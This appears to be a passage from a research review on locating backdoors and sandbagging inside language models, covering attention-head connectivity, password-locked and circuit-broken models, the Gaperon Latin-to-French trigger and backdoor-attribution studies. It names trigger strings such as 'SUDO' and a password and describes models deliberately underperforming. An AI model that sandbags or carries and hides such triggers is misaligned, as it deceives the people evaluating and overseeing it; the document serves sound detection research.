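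The size of the push also matters near a bend like this one. Suppose the researcher pushes *s* up and down by 3 and divides the difference in *y* by 6. The estimated slope is 0.17 on a clean prompt and 0.83 on a triggered one, so the apparent change is 0.67 instead of 1. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* deals with flat stretches by evaluating the derivative at eleven levels of activity. That makes sense for recovering fixed wiring, but averaging over levels would give the same answer with and without the trigger.

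### Which problems of brain imaging remain?

Some of the problems in brain connectivity research disappear in a language model. It has no blood-flow delay or scanner noise, and running the same prompt twice gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. The researcher can also record every component, but an analysis that uses only P and Q still ignores the others. Coactivation is as much of a problem as it is in the brain, and indirect influence, nonlinear responses and the large number of possible tests also remain.

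Other problems are new, or at least take a different form. One is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A voxel in a brain scan also mixes signals from many neurons, and a finer scanner would reduce that mixing, but with superposition even a perfect recording of a single neuron mixes several concepts. A trigger might change a connection along only one of the many directions in a head's output, and a measure that covers the whole head could miss it.

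Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a replacement for the MLP layers, made of features that are easier to interpret. When they ran an 18-layer model with the largest replacement, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. They correct the remaining errors for each prompt they study, but note that the replacement may still use different internal mechanisms from the original model. They check its connections by intervening on the original model.

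Interventions have their own problem, called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main heads that copy the name "Mary", the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation across several model families on ordinary text. It varied a lot from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the missing head.

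Part of it comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. If *S* and *S′* are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and *D* is what the head contributed directly to the correct token's logit, the change in that logit is about

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\, D$$

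when no other component responds. Take a logit of 15, a direct contribution of 0.5, and a factor that shrinks by just 2%. The logit falls by only 0.21, so more than half of the lost contribution seems to have come back without any other head doing anything. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may explain about 30% of self-repair.

Brains also compensate. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding that the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working despite disturbances also make Granger causality analysis fail. In a transformer, unlike in a brain, researchers can freeze the compensating parts. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect.

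An intervention can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting activity to zero or adding noise, as in the first experiments on Gaperon, can do this and invalidate the results. A small push is less risky, but it reveals only how the model behaves near its current state. In the example with max(0, *s*), small pushes on clean prompts would suggest that *s* has no influence. It seems sensible to measure the derivative with small pushes and then check the result with larger changes taken from real text.

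### Why Granger causality fails

One could try to avoid interventions by treating layers as moments in time. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes the residual stream this way, as a system that evolves from layer to layer. Granger causality would then test whether the output of P in layer 5 improves a prediction of the output of Q in layer 12 that already uses the model's earlier state.

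For Q, that earlier state is the residual stream entering layer 12. If *X* stands for the stream at all the positions that Q can use, then *y* = *f*(*X*) exactly, where *f* is the calculation that Q performs. Therefore

$$\text{var}(y \mid X) = \text{var}(y \mid X, s) = 0$$

Knowing *s* cannot improve a prediction that is already perfect. The usual measure would be the logarithm of zero divided by zero.

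This holds whether or not P influences Q. Suppose the stream contains *x* = *s* + *r*, where *s* is P's contribution and *r* is that of all other components, and Q computes *y* = 2*x*. Increasing *s* by 1 increases *y* by 2, so P influences Q. But *x* determines *y*, so adding *s* to a prediction that already uses *x* doesn't improve it. This is because all of P's influence on Q passes through the stream.

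In practice, a researcher would probably fit a linear regression, which leaves some error because *f* is nonlinear. The seed might help predict that error, but this would indicate a poor fit, not influence. Leaving part of the stream out of the regression also creates error to explain and brings back the problem of coactivation, since the missing part may contain a signal that drives both heads.

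Treating token positions as time steps does not solve the problem either. Each new token adds information, so past activity no longer determines future activity exactly. But if P responds to a French word immediately and Q responds to the same word one token later, P's past predicts Q's present even if P has no effect on Q, just as the barometer predicts the rain.

### Is complete measurement enough?

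*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether being able to record and change everything in a system, as is possible in a language model, would remove most of these difficulties. Jonas and Kording studied a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation in which they could record and alter all 3,510 transistors, and they treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

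Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still produced the first picture of each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game, but this does not show that they are specialised for it. They perform simple operations such as addition, which many other programs could also use. An ablation experiment on a backdoored model could mislead in the same way. If disabling a head stops the triggered behaviour but not three other behaviours, the head may still do ordinary work that those three don't need.

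Passive measurements were also misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel although they were not directly involved in producing it. Granger causality analysis correctly indicated that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But it also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the chip, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

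Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to smoothed averages over areas of a chip, much like the signals neuroscientists record from brain tissue. Although the chip contains no randomness, the method found relationships because the averages left out most of the chip's state, which left something to predict. A full recording would have caused the same problem as in a transformer.

Jonas and Kording conclude that even with unlimited data, neuroscientists could not understand the brain using current methods. They wanted the methods to reveal how the chip's parts work together to process information. Finding the connections that a trigger alters is a narrower goal, and derivatives measure those connections more directly than any of the methods they tried. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a list of altered connections would explain a backdoor, but less reason to doubt that we could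 compile one.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also suggests that isolating one computation at a time would have helped, for example by controlling exactly which code the chip was running. A researcher who knows the trigger can come close to this by running the same text with the trigger and with a sham trigger.

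## Do connections inside language models measurably change with context?

Connections inside language models do change with context, at least the few that researchers have tested by intervening on them. Mohapatra and Bassett perturbed the same attention heads by the same amount under two different instructions, and later heads responded differently. Another 2026 study found that correlations between all of a model's heads also changed between when it answered honestly and when the prompt told it to underperform, but that result is harder to interpret. In both studies the context was mostly an instruction in plain English, not a hidden trigger.

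### Pushing the same heads under two instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett gave each model three facts about arrows between points A, B and C, for example that the arrow from A to B is present and the arrow from A to C is absent. The two questions were whether the arrows form a path from A through B to C and whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. They used only sets of facts for which the two questions have opposite answers.

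In each model they chose three attention heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. Each of these sites has a task direction, which is the average difference in its activity between the two questions, minus the part that separates "true" answers from "false" ones. The researchers moved a head's output up and then down along this direction by *δ* = 2 standard deviations, let the rest of the model respond, and calculated the influence of site *i* on a later site *j*:

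$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the later site's positions along its own task direction after the upward and downward pushes, measured in standard deviations. An influence of 0.1 means that moving the source by one standard deviation moves the later site by 0.1 standard deviations. The directions and push size are the same for both questions.

They did this in five models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon-H1-7B and Falcon-H1-1.5B. The smallest gave these averages:

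| Connection in Falcon-H1-1.5B | Path question | Direct-arrow question |
|---|---|---|
| H1 to H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H1 to H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| H1 to the residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

All these influences are small. Moving H1 from two standard deviations below its usual output to two above shifted H3 by 0.04 standard deviations under the path question and by 0.10 under the other. H1's influence on H3 more than doubled while its influence on the residual stream fell by about a fifth, so a change in normalisation that scaled every connection by a similar factor can't explain both changes.

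In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2. Its influence on H3 was stronger under the direct-arrow question in Gemma and Llama, and its influence on the residual stream was weaker in Qwen and Falcon-H1-7B.

### How much the pattern rotates

Mohapatra and Bassett also compared these changes with changes in importance, meaning how far the correct answer's lead over the wrong one falls when they replace a site's activity with its average. They listed the six influences between the four sites as one vector, the four importances as another, and measured the angle between each vector's values under the two questions:

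$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_{path}\cdot v_{direct}}{\lVert v_{path}\rVert\,\lVert v_{direct}\rVert}$$

The angle measures changes in the relative pattern and ignores overall size. If two influences go from (0.3, 0) to (0.6, 0), the angle is zero even though one of them has doubled. If they go from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.3), it is 45°.

| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all four sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
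|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.17° | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.98° | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.22° | 13.48° | 4.89° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.83° | 8.50° | 12.65° |

With all four sites included, influence rotated more than importance in every model, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. However, the residual stream site is far more important than any single head and makes up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, which leaves that vector little room to rotate. Without this site, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and every interval includes zero. The evidence that connections change is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change more than the importance of the components they join does.

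### Switching the task without changing the text

A different question means different words in the prompt. To separate the model's internal task from its text, Mohapatra and Bassett used a simpler pair of questions in Gemma and Qwen, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They averaged the difference in the residual stream between the two, using reference prompts on which both questions have the same answer:

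$$\Delta_{task} = \big\langle H_{\text{fact 2}} - H_{\text{fact 1}} \big\rangle$$

They then ran the model on a prompt that asked about Fact 1 and added this difference just before layer 12, at every position from the fact number to the end of the prompt. They subtracted it to switch from Fact 2 to Fact 1. Both models answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differ, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the two answers are the same. Two random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers in either model.

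After the edit, the same heads responded to a different fact. In Gemma, changing Fact 1 from absent to present had produced a mean squared response of 16.4 in H3, and changing Fact 2 had produced 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 and 16.7. The influences between the four sites also moved closer to those seen when the text actually asks the other question, with the squared distance falling by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

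This resemblance is not very surprising, because the edit gives the later layers roughly what they would have received from the other question. Still, it shows that adding a fixed vector early in the network is enough to rearrange connections much later. A trigger could in principle work the same way, by causing early layers to write such a vector.

### Predicting a response from the right context

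If the connection from H2 to H3 depends on the task, a description of it measured under one task should predict H3 less well under the other. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this by pushing H2 up and down along two directions related to the facts. For direction *k*, let $a_k$ be the resulting difference in H2's full output and $b_k$ the difference in H3's. The response map is

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k\, a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

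For the same prompt, they made one map before the task edit and one after. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt with one fact changed, and used the maps to predict how H3 would change. Compared with the average of the two maps, the map from the matching condition reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen.

The remaining error differs a lot between the models. If predicting no change in H3 counts as 100% error, the average map has an error of 39% in Gemma and the matching map 18%. In Qwen, the errors are 85% and 81%. A map built from two directions evidently captures most of what passes from H2 to H3 in Gemma but little in Qwen, so the matching map's small gain in Qwen is weaker evidence about whether the connection changed.

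The best-controlled comparison used versions of the two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on such diagrams. The models had to say whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow was always absent, so the correct answer was always "false", and the prompts differed only in whether the second arrow was present. The first arrow mattered only if it was. The researchers gave H2 the same push in both situations. When the second arrow was present, the mean squared response of H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, which makes the typical response about 18% and 24% larger. After subtracting the effect of random pushes, however, the difference in Gemma was clearly positive for one of the two arrows tested and slightly negative for the other.

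### Three heads out of 672

Gemma-2-9B has 672 attention heads, which make 220,416 pairs in different layers. Mohapatra and Bassett measured influence within three of those pairs, and from heads to the residual stream in three other connections. They had chosen the heads because removing them damaged the model's answers on a separate set of prompts, so circular analysis does not explain the changes in influence. But these connections may not be typical of the rest. The researchers also chose the models partly based on whether they could find heads that contributed measurably to the answer.

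Even these heads explain little of the behaviour. When the researchers restored H2 or H3 to its original output and left the task edit in place, this reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's shift in the answer. A measurable change in a connection may therefore contribute almost nothing to the change in the output. The researchers did examine which facts every head responded to, and found that most heads in the late layers responded to different facts after the edit. But this change in the heads' activity could happen with or without a change in the connections between them.

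There was also no third prompt that reworded one of the original questions, so we don't know how much influence varies when only the wording changes.

### Networks of correlated heads

Correlations cover far more of a model, since one set of recordings gives a value for every pair. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) analyzed the outputs of MLP layers with independent component analysis, a standard way of splitting a brain scan into groups of regions that are active together. They found groups of neurons that recurred across different texts. Silencing ten of these groups in GPT-2, less than 2% of its neurons, reduced its accuracy at classifying news from 86% to 56%, while silencing a random 15% left it at 85%. The neurons in these groups clearly matter, but the method finds them because they are active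 together and does not isolate the effect of any particular context.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, built networks of attention heads from correlated activity. They measured how closely each network resembled a "small world", in which heads form tight clusters but short chains of links connect distant heads. Models with a higher small-world index did better on reasoning problems, but across the six models compared, the index also rose with model size. It rose during the training of a single model too, while the model's other abilities were also improving. The study didn't compare contexts, so it doesn't show whether a trigger would change the network.

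Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) added such a comparison in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They gave four models the same 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with a prompt asking for correct answers and once with a prompt that gave the model an incentive to sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test) by answering wrongly. Each time, they recorded every attention head's output at the last token before the answer.

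A head's output is a vector, so an ordinary correlation between two numbers is not enough. The researchers first reduced each head's outputs to its *K* main directions of variation. They then found the combination of directions in one head that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other, then the next strongest that is unrelated to the first, and so on. This gives *K* canonical correlations, $\rho_1$ to $\rho_K$, which they combined into a single strength for the edge between heads *i* and *j*:

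$$S_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\ln\!\left(1-\rho_{ij,r}^2\right)$$

A canonical correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the sum, and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so the sum depends mostly on strong correlations. The researchers kept the strongest 25% of edges in each condition and weighted them equally. They chose 25% because it is the middle of the range most brain network studies use.

Next they divided the heads into communities, groups of heads with more connections to each other than to the rest of the network. They did this once, using honest answers to a different set of 400 questions, and kept the communities fixed. For each head, they calculated the share of all other heads that were both in its community and connected to it.

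This share fell under the sandbagging prompt in all four models, with each of four algorithms for finding communities. The table gives the range across the algorithms, in percentage points. The last column compares the honest prompt with a paraphrase of it.

| Model | Change under sandbagging | Change under a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | −1.08 to −1.66 | −0.13 to −0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.31 to −0.70 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
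| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.69 to −1.27 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.50 to −0.55 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The smallest fall under sandbagging, 0.31 points, is larger than the largest change under a paraphrase, 0.24 points. The falls look small partly because they are measured as a share of all other heads. In Mistral, with one of the algorithms, the average head's connections within its own community reached 7.0% of all other heads in the model when the model answered honestly and 5.9% when it sandbagged. The network always contains 25% of the possible edges, so 28% of its edges lay within communities when the model answered honestly and 24% when it sandbagged.

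The fixed number of edges also means that the result does not show whether the heads became less correlated overall. If every correlation weakened by the same proportion, the strongest quarter would contain the same pairs and the measure would not change. Any edges lost within communities must be replaced by edges between them, so the result shows only that the strongest correlations moved.

### Does the fall come from changed connections?

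The 16 comparisons are effectively four observations, one per model, because the four algorithms all analysed the same pair of networks in each model. If falls and rises were equally likely, all four would fall one time in sixteen. The paraphrase strengthens the evidence because it shows roughly how much the measure changes when only the wording does.

A paraphrase is a mild control, however. The researchers defined the communities using honest answers, so any prompt that moved the model far enough from its usual way of answering might weaken them. Niyigaba and colleagues tried five further prompts on Mistral and Qwen, and the changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.21 points. The two most useful prompts were instructions to answer at random and never to answer, since they too should stop the model from simply giving the correct answer. But none of the controls required consistently wrong answers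 for an innocent reason, such as writing the wrong options for a quiz. Without such a control, we can't distinguish the effect of sandbagging from the effect of avoiding correct answers in general.

Coactivation could also explain the fall. Many late heads probably respond to the letter the model is about to give, which varies from question to question under the honest prompt. If a sandbagging model gave mostly one or two letters, this shared signal would vary less and the correlations would weaken. Mistral scored 24% and Qwen 27% under the sandbagging prompt, which is about what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the prompt asking for random answers may be evidence against it, depending on how the models followed that instruction.

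Mohapatra and Bassett's pushes avoid this problem. If the same push to H1 produces a different response in H3 under another instruction, H1's influence on H3 has changed. A correlation network can't show this, no matter how many pairs it covers. The push doesn't show why the influence changed, and the reason could be a different answer or different wording.

Testing a whole model with pushes takes a lot of compute but is possible. Each push reaches every later head at once, so pushing each of Gemma's 672 heads up and down along one direction would take 1,344 runs per prompt.

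### Removing the heads that lost connections

Niyigaba and colleagues then intervened on attention heads rather than connections. In each community, they picked the heads that had lost the most connections under sandbagging and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. With the sandbagging prompt still present, Mistral's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% and Qwen's from 27% to 65%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 22% for Mistral and 27% for Qwen.

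They also compared their selection with random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and with sets with similar numbers of connections. In every model, their selection recovered more accuracy than the average of 20 such sets, and accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. In Mistral and Qwen, random heads with outputs of similar size did not reproduce the effect either.

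This is good evidence that the selected heads help carry out the instruction to underperform, but not that their connections changed. Zeroing a head removes everything it does, and a head could lose correlations simply because its own activity had changed. Niyigaba and colleagues say that they have not established a causal relationship between the networks and sandbagging. They also found that other similarity measures selected different heads, and that removing those heads recovered much of the accuracy too. The method therefore seems to find some of the heads involved, but it does not identify a single circuit.

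A simpler method would be to choose the heads whose activity changes most between the two conditions. Niyigaba and colleagues compared this with their own method, which selects heads by connectivity, in nine models that sandbagged. Selecting by connectivity recovered more accuracy in all nine. The advantage was less than four points in six models, but 32 points in one and 50 in another.

### Password-locked models

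The prompts so far told the models openly what to do. A password-locked model is closer to a backdoor. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password is a trigger like a sleeper agent's, except that it switches on an ability rather than harmful behaviour. They tested whether fine-tuning would bring out the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it.

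Niyigaba and colleagues applied their method to two password-locked versions of Mistral and two circuit-broken versions, which had extra training that pushes the model's internal activity away from its original values when the password is absent. They built the networks without the password, because an investigator who knew it would not need to search for the heads. They compared the locked model answering normally with the same model after they had written the opening words of its reply, which committed it to stating the correct answer. These words partly restore the ability, so they stand in for the honest condition.

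| Accuracy (%) | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words alone | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Opening words and removal of the selected heads | 57.6 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training adjustments to the selected heads only | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Removing the heads added almost nothing to the effect of the opening words. Training small adjustments to those heads worked much better than fine-tuning the whole model in three of the four cases. In the two locked models, however, it did only about as well as the opening words alone, or slightly worse. The selected heads made a large difference only in the last model.

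For these models, Niyigaba and colleagues report accuracy but not whether connectivity within communities fell, so the main finding remains untested on a trained-in trigger. The comparison is also less controlled than for the prompted models, because the last token before the answer belongs to different text in the two conditions, and that alone could change the correlations. Even a clear success would need some caution, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more easily than models that underperform because of their own goals.

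### Where an intervention works

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, show how much an intervention can add to a measured difference. They built sandbagging versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. At every layer they found the direction *v* in the residual stream that leads from the model's average activity when sandbagging to its average when honest. They then edited the residual stream *h* of a sandbagging run at a single layer:

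$$h \;\mapsto\; h + (t^{*} - h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $t^{*}$ is the average honest position along *v*, so the edit sets this one direction to its honest value and leaves the others unchanged. In 28 of the 33 versions made without circuit breaking, a single edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy, and the median recovery was 96%.

The edit worked only at some layers, although the honest and sandbagging averages differ at all of them. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that early layers write the decision to sandbag along *v*, and a later layer reads it and fixes the answer. An edit made too early is overwritten, and one made after the answer is fixed has no effect. This explanation fits the results only roughly. In one version of Llama, the writing peaked at layer 15 and the answer was fixed near layer 22, but the edit worked from layer 11 to layer 19. Still, a researcher who only compared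 activity between the two conditions would see a difference at every layer and could not tell which layers still affected the answer.

In the circuit-broken models, no single-layer edit worked, because the training had spread the change over many directions and layers. Tan and colleagues could still unlock these models by storing the keys and values that the attention heads compute from the password and inserting them into a run without the password. They prove that this gives the same answers as including the password in the prompt.

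The real password was DEPLOYMENT-7731 between two vertical bars, but changing the number to 0000, or using the unrelated word GALVANIZE with a different number, unlocked the models just as well. Leaving out the bars reduced the recovery to between 60% and 70%. The models had apparently learned to respond to the format more than to the exact words. A researcher who used one of these wrong passwords as a sham trigger would have unlocked the models in both conditions and might have concluded that the real password changed nothing.

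## What does the circuitry of a known backdoor look like?

Researchers have mapped Gaperon-8B's backdoor, which a Latin phrase triggers to switch the model from English to French, in more detail than any other. Its circuitry is spread across many components. Many attention heads each contribute a little to recognising the phrase. Their combined signal travels through the middle layers at one token position, and the late layers turn it into French, partly with heads that the model also uses for ordinary French. Studies of other backdoors report more compact circuits, though some of the difference comes from their measurement methods.

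### From Latin to French in three phases

Kulumba and colleagues divide the circuit into three phases. In the first, heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information from the nine trigger tokens and write it into the residual stream at the last one, which is also the final position of the prompt. When the researchers restored the intact residual stream at this position, the recovery of French rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine positions brought back nearly all the French even at layer 0, so the early heads only have to move and combine information already present at those positions.

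The researchers then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest head restored only 2–3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20–25%. With a scrambled phrase, every head's effect was close to zero. These results apply only to those four layers. Restoring the whole attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the layer's role remains unclear after preliminary tests.

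In the second phase, the signal passes through layers 8 to 30. To follow it, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they detected almost no French in layers 17 to 26. Corrupting the final position in the middle of the network still removed about 95% of the switch, which shows that the signal was present there.

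Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction that separates French from English. A probe that reads only that direction would give zero for an orthogonal signal, however strong the signal was. But the evidence that the signal is orthogonal is weak. When they computed the French–English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes support the narrower conclusion that a detector trained on ordinary French would miss this signal.

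In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Some of that recovery is also counted in the figures for the early heads, because the heads influence the output partly through this MLP. In a perfect chain of three components, restoring any one of them would recover 100% of the effect.

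The effect of corrupting a single position is less surprising in the last layers, because the model computes its prediction from that position. Corrupting it there would disrupt almost any behaviour, and it did sometimes make the output incoherent. The result is more informative for the middle layers. Later heads could still have attended to the Latin tokens again and restored the switch, but they mostly did not.

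### How many heads does the trigger share with ordinary French?

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger uses the heads that normally control the output language. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which also contain a trigger for German. For each language, they made ten sham triggers, which were invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger.

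They cut 1,000 English passages into a context and a continuation, and translated both. To find the "trigger heads", they averaged each head's output over prompts with an English context and the real trigger. They then inserted this average into a run with a sham trigger and measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{sham, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{sham})$$

where *y* is the first token of the French or German continuation. To find the "language heads", they left out the trigger and patched from runs with a French context into runs with an English one, again scoring a French continuation. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish.

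They compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If *X* heads are in both sets, the index is

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The reported range of 0.18 to 0.43 means that three to six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. Three shared heads give 0.18, four give 0.25, five give 0.33 and six give 0.43. In the 8B model, five heads were shared for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

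Random sets are a lenient comparison, though. Both tests score heads by how much more likely they make a French token, so a head that promotes French will score well in both, whatever activated it. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger eventually acts through ordinary French-promoting heads, but little evidence of how the model recognises the phrase.

The location of the heads fits this reading. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network. The trigger representation forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers across the three model sizes, and between 7.5% and 12.5% in the 8B model. In the 8B model, that is roughly layers 2 to 4, slightly earlier than the layers Kulumba and colleagues identified.

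Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads are necessary by removing them. This made German continuations harder to predict than removing random heads did, but it had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that extensive French training gave these models alternative routes. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B therefore seems to use the shared heads without depending on them.

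### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

A component can respond perfectly to a trigger and still have no effect on the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Forensics* using sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, break a model's activity into simpler features. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text, and scored each one with F1. This score combines the share of triggers a feature catches with the share of its activations that occur on triggers. An F1 of 1 means the feature has no misses and no false alarms.

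At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contain features with an F1 of 1.0, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control over whether the model wrote French. Removing a selected set of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one on prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. Removing the selected attention features, including one with an F1 of 1.0, did not reduce the French at all, and adding an attention feature produced French on only 1% of prompts.

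Attention may still be important to the backdoor. The early heads have already assembled the signal by layer 15, so later heads may detect it without adding anything important to it. Running the same experiment in layers 3 to 7 would be a fairer test of attention's role.

Stopping a behaviour was also easier than causing it. At layer 15, removing features cut triggered German from 92% to zero, but adding a feature in the same set of runs never produced German. Testing only whether a feature could start the behaviour would have missed features that the German backdoor needed.

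### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Gaperon learned its triggers during its initial training, whereas most other studies add a backdoor to a finished model. An early example from 2023, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, examined models that switched to toxic language and found that early-layer MLPs and the initial token embeddings were most important to the backdoor. MLPs can recognise a longer phrase only after attention heads have gathered information about its tokens at one position.

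In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added three backdoors to Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 training examples for each. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it refuse every request after "Current year: 2024", and one made it answer harmful requests containing "SUDO".

A probe trained on the residual stream at the last token separated triggered prompts from clean ones with 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. This is weak evidence of a backdoor mechanism, because the triggered prompts contain the word "SUDO", and a probe might detect that word just as well in a model with no backdoor.

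To find the heads involved, they inserted each head's average output on triggered prompts into a clean run and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became. Most heads had almost no effect. They then ranked the heads and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked, in percent.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
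|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2, harmful answers | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

According to the paper's summary, removing about 3% of heads reduces the success rate by over 90%. A later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats this claim. The claim is true for only two of the six combinations in the table.

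Even the smaller reductions can be misleading. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication of the refusal experiments. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 gave the exact trained refusal on 65% of new prompts, close to the original result. But most of the other answers were refusals in different words, such as "We are sorry", so the model still refused about 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5, removing heads restored some good answers, but it began to damage answers to ordinary prompts after only two heads.

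Yu and colleagues had more success with a single vector, the sum of the average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads. Adding it to the residual stream at the best layer caused the backdoor behaviour on 27% to 100% of clean prompts, while vectors made from random heads did so on at most 7%. The heads' outputs can therefore activate the backdoor, even where removing those heads fails to stop it. Subtracting the vector is less useful as a repair. In Llama-2 it reduced the exact refusals by 95% but undid only 46% of the damage by the replication's measure of answer quality.

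### A small cut through a larger circuit

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller set of components to remove. They trained a mask that switches individual neurons on or off in both the attention and MLP layers. The training rewarded normal answers with and without the trigger, and penalised each neuron removed. In Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, removing 0.42% of neurons cut refusals from 100% to zero. The model's answers to triggered prompts then overlapped with normal answers about as much as the original model's did, so it had not just reworded its refusals. Across two models and three backdoors, they removed between 0.08% and 0.42% of neurons.

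*SafeSeek* concludes that backdoors rely on small, specialised circuits that are separate from normal abilities. The success of the cut does not establish this, because a small cut can disable a large circuit, just as closing one bridge can stop all traffic between two towns in a large road network. The training was designed to find the smallest cut that worked.

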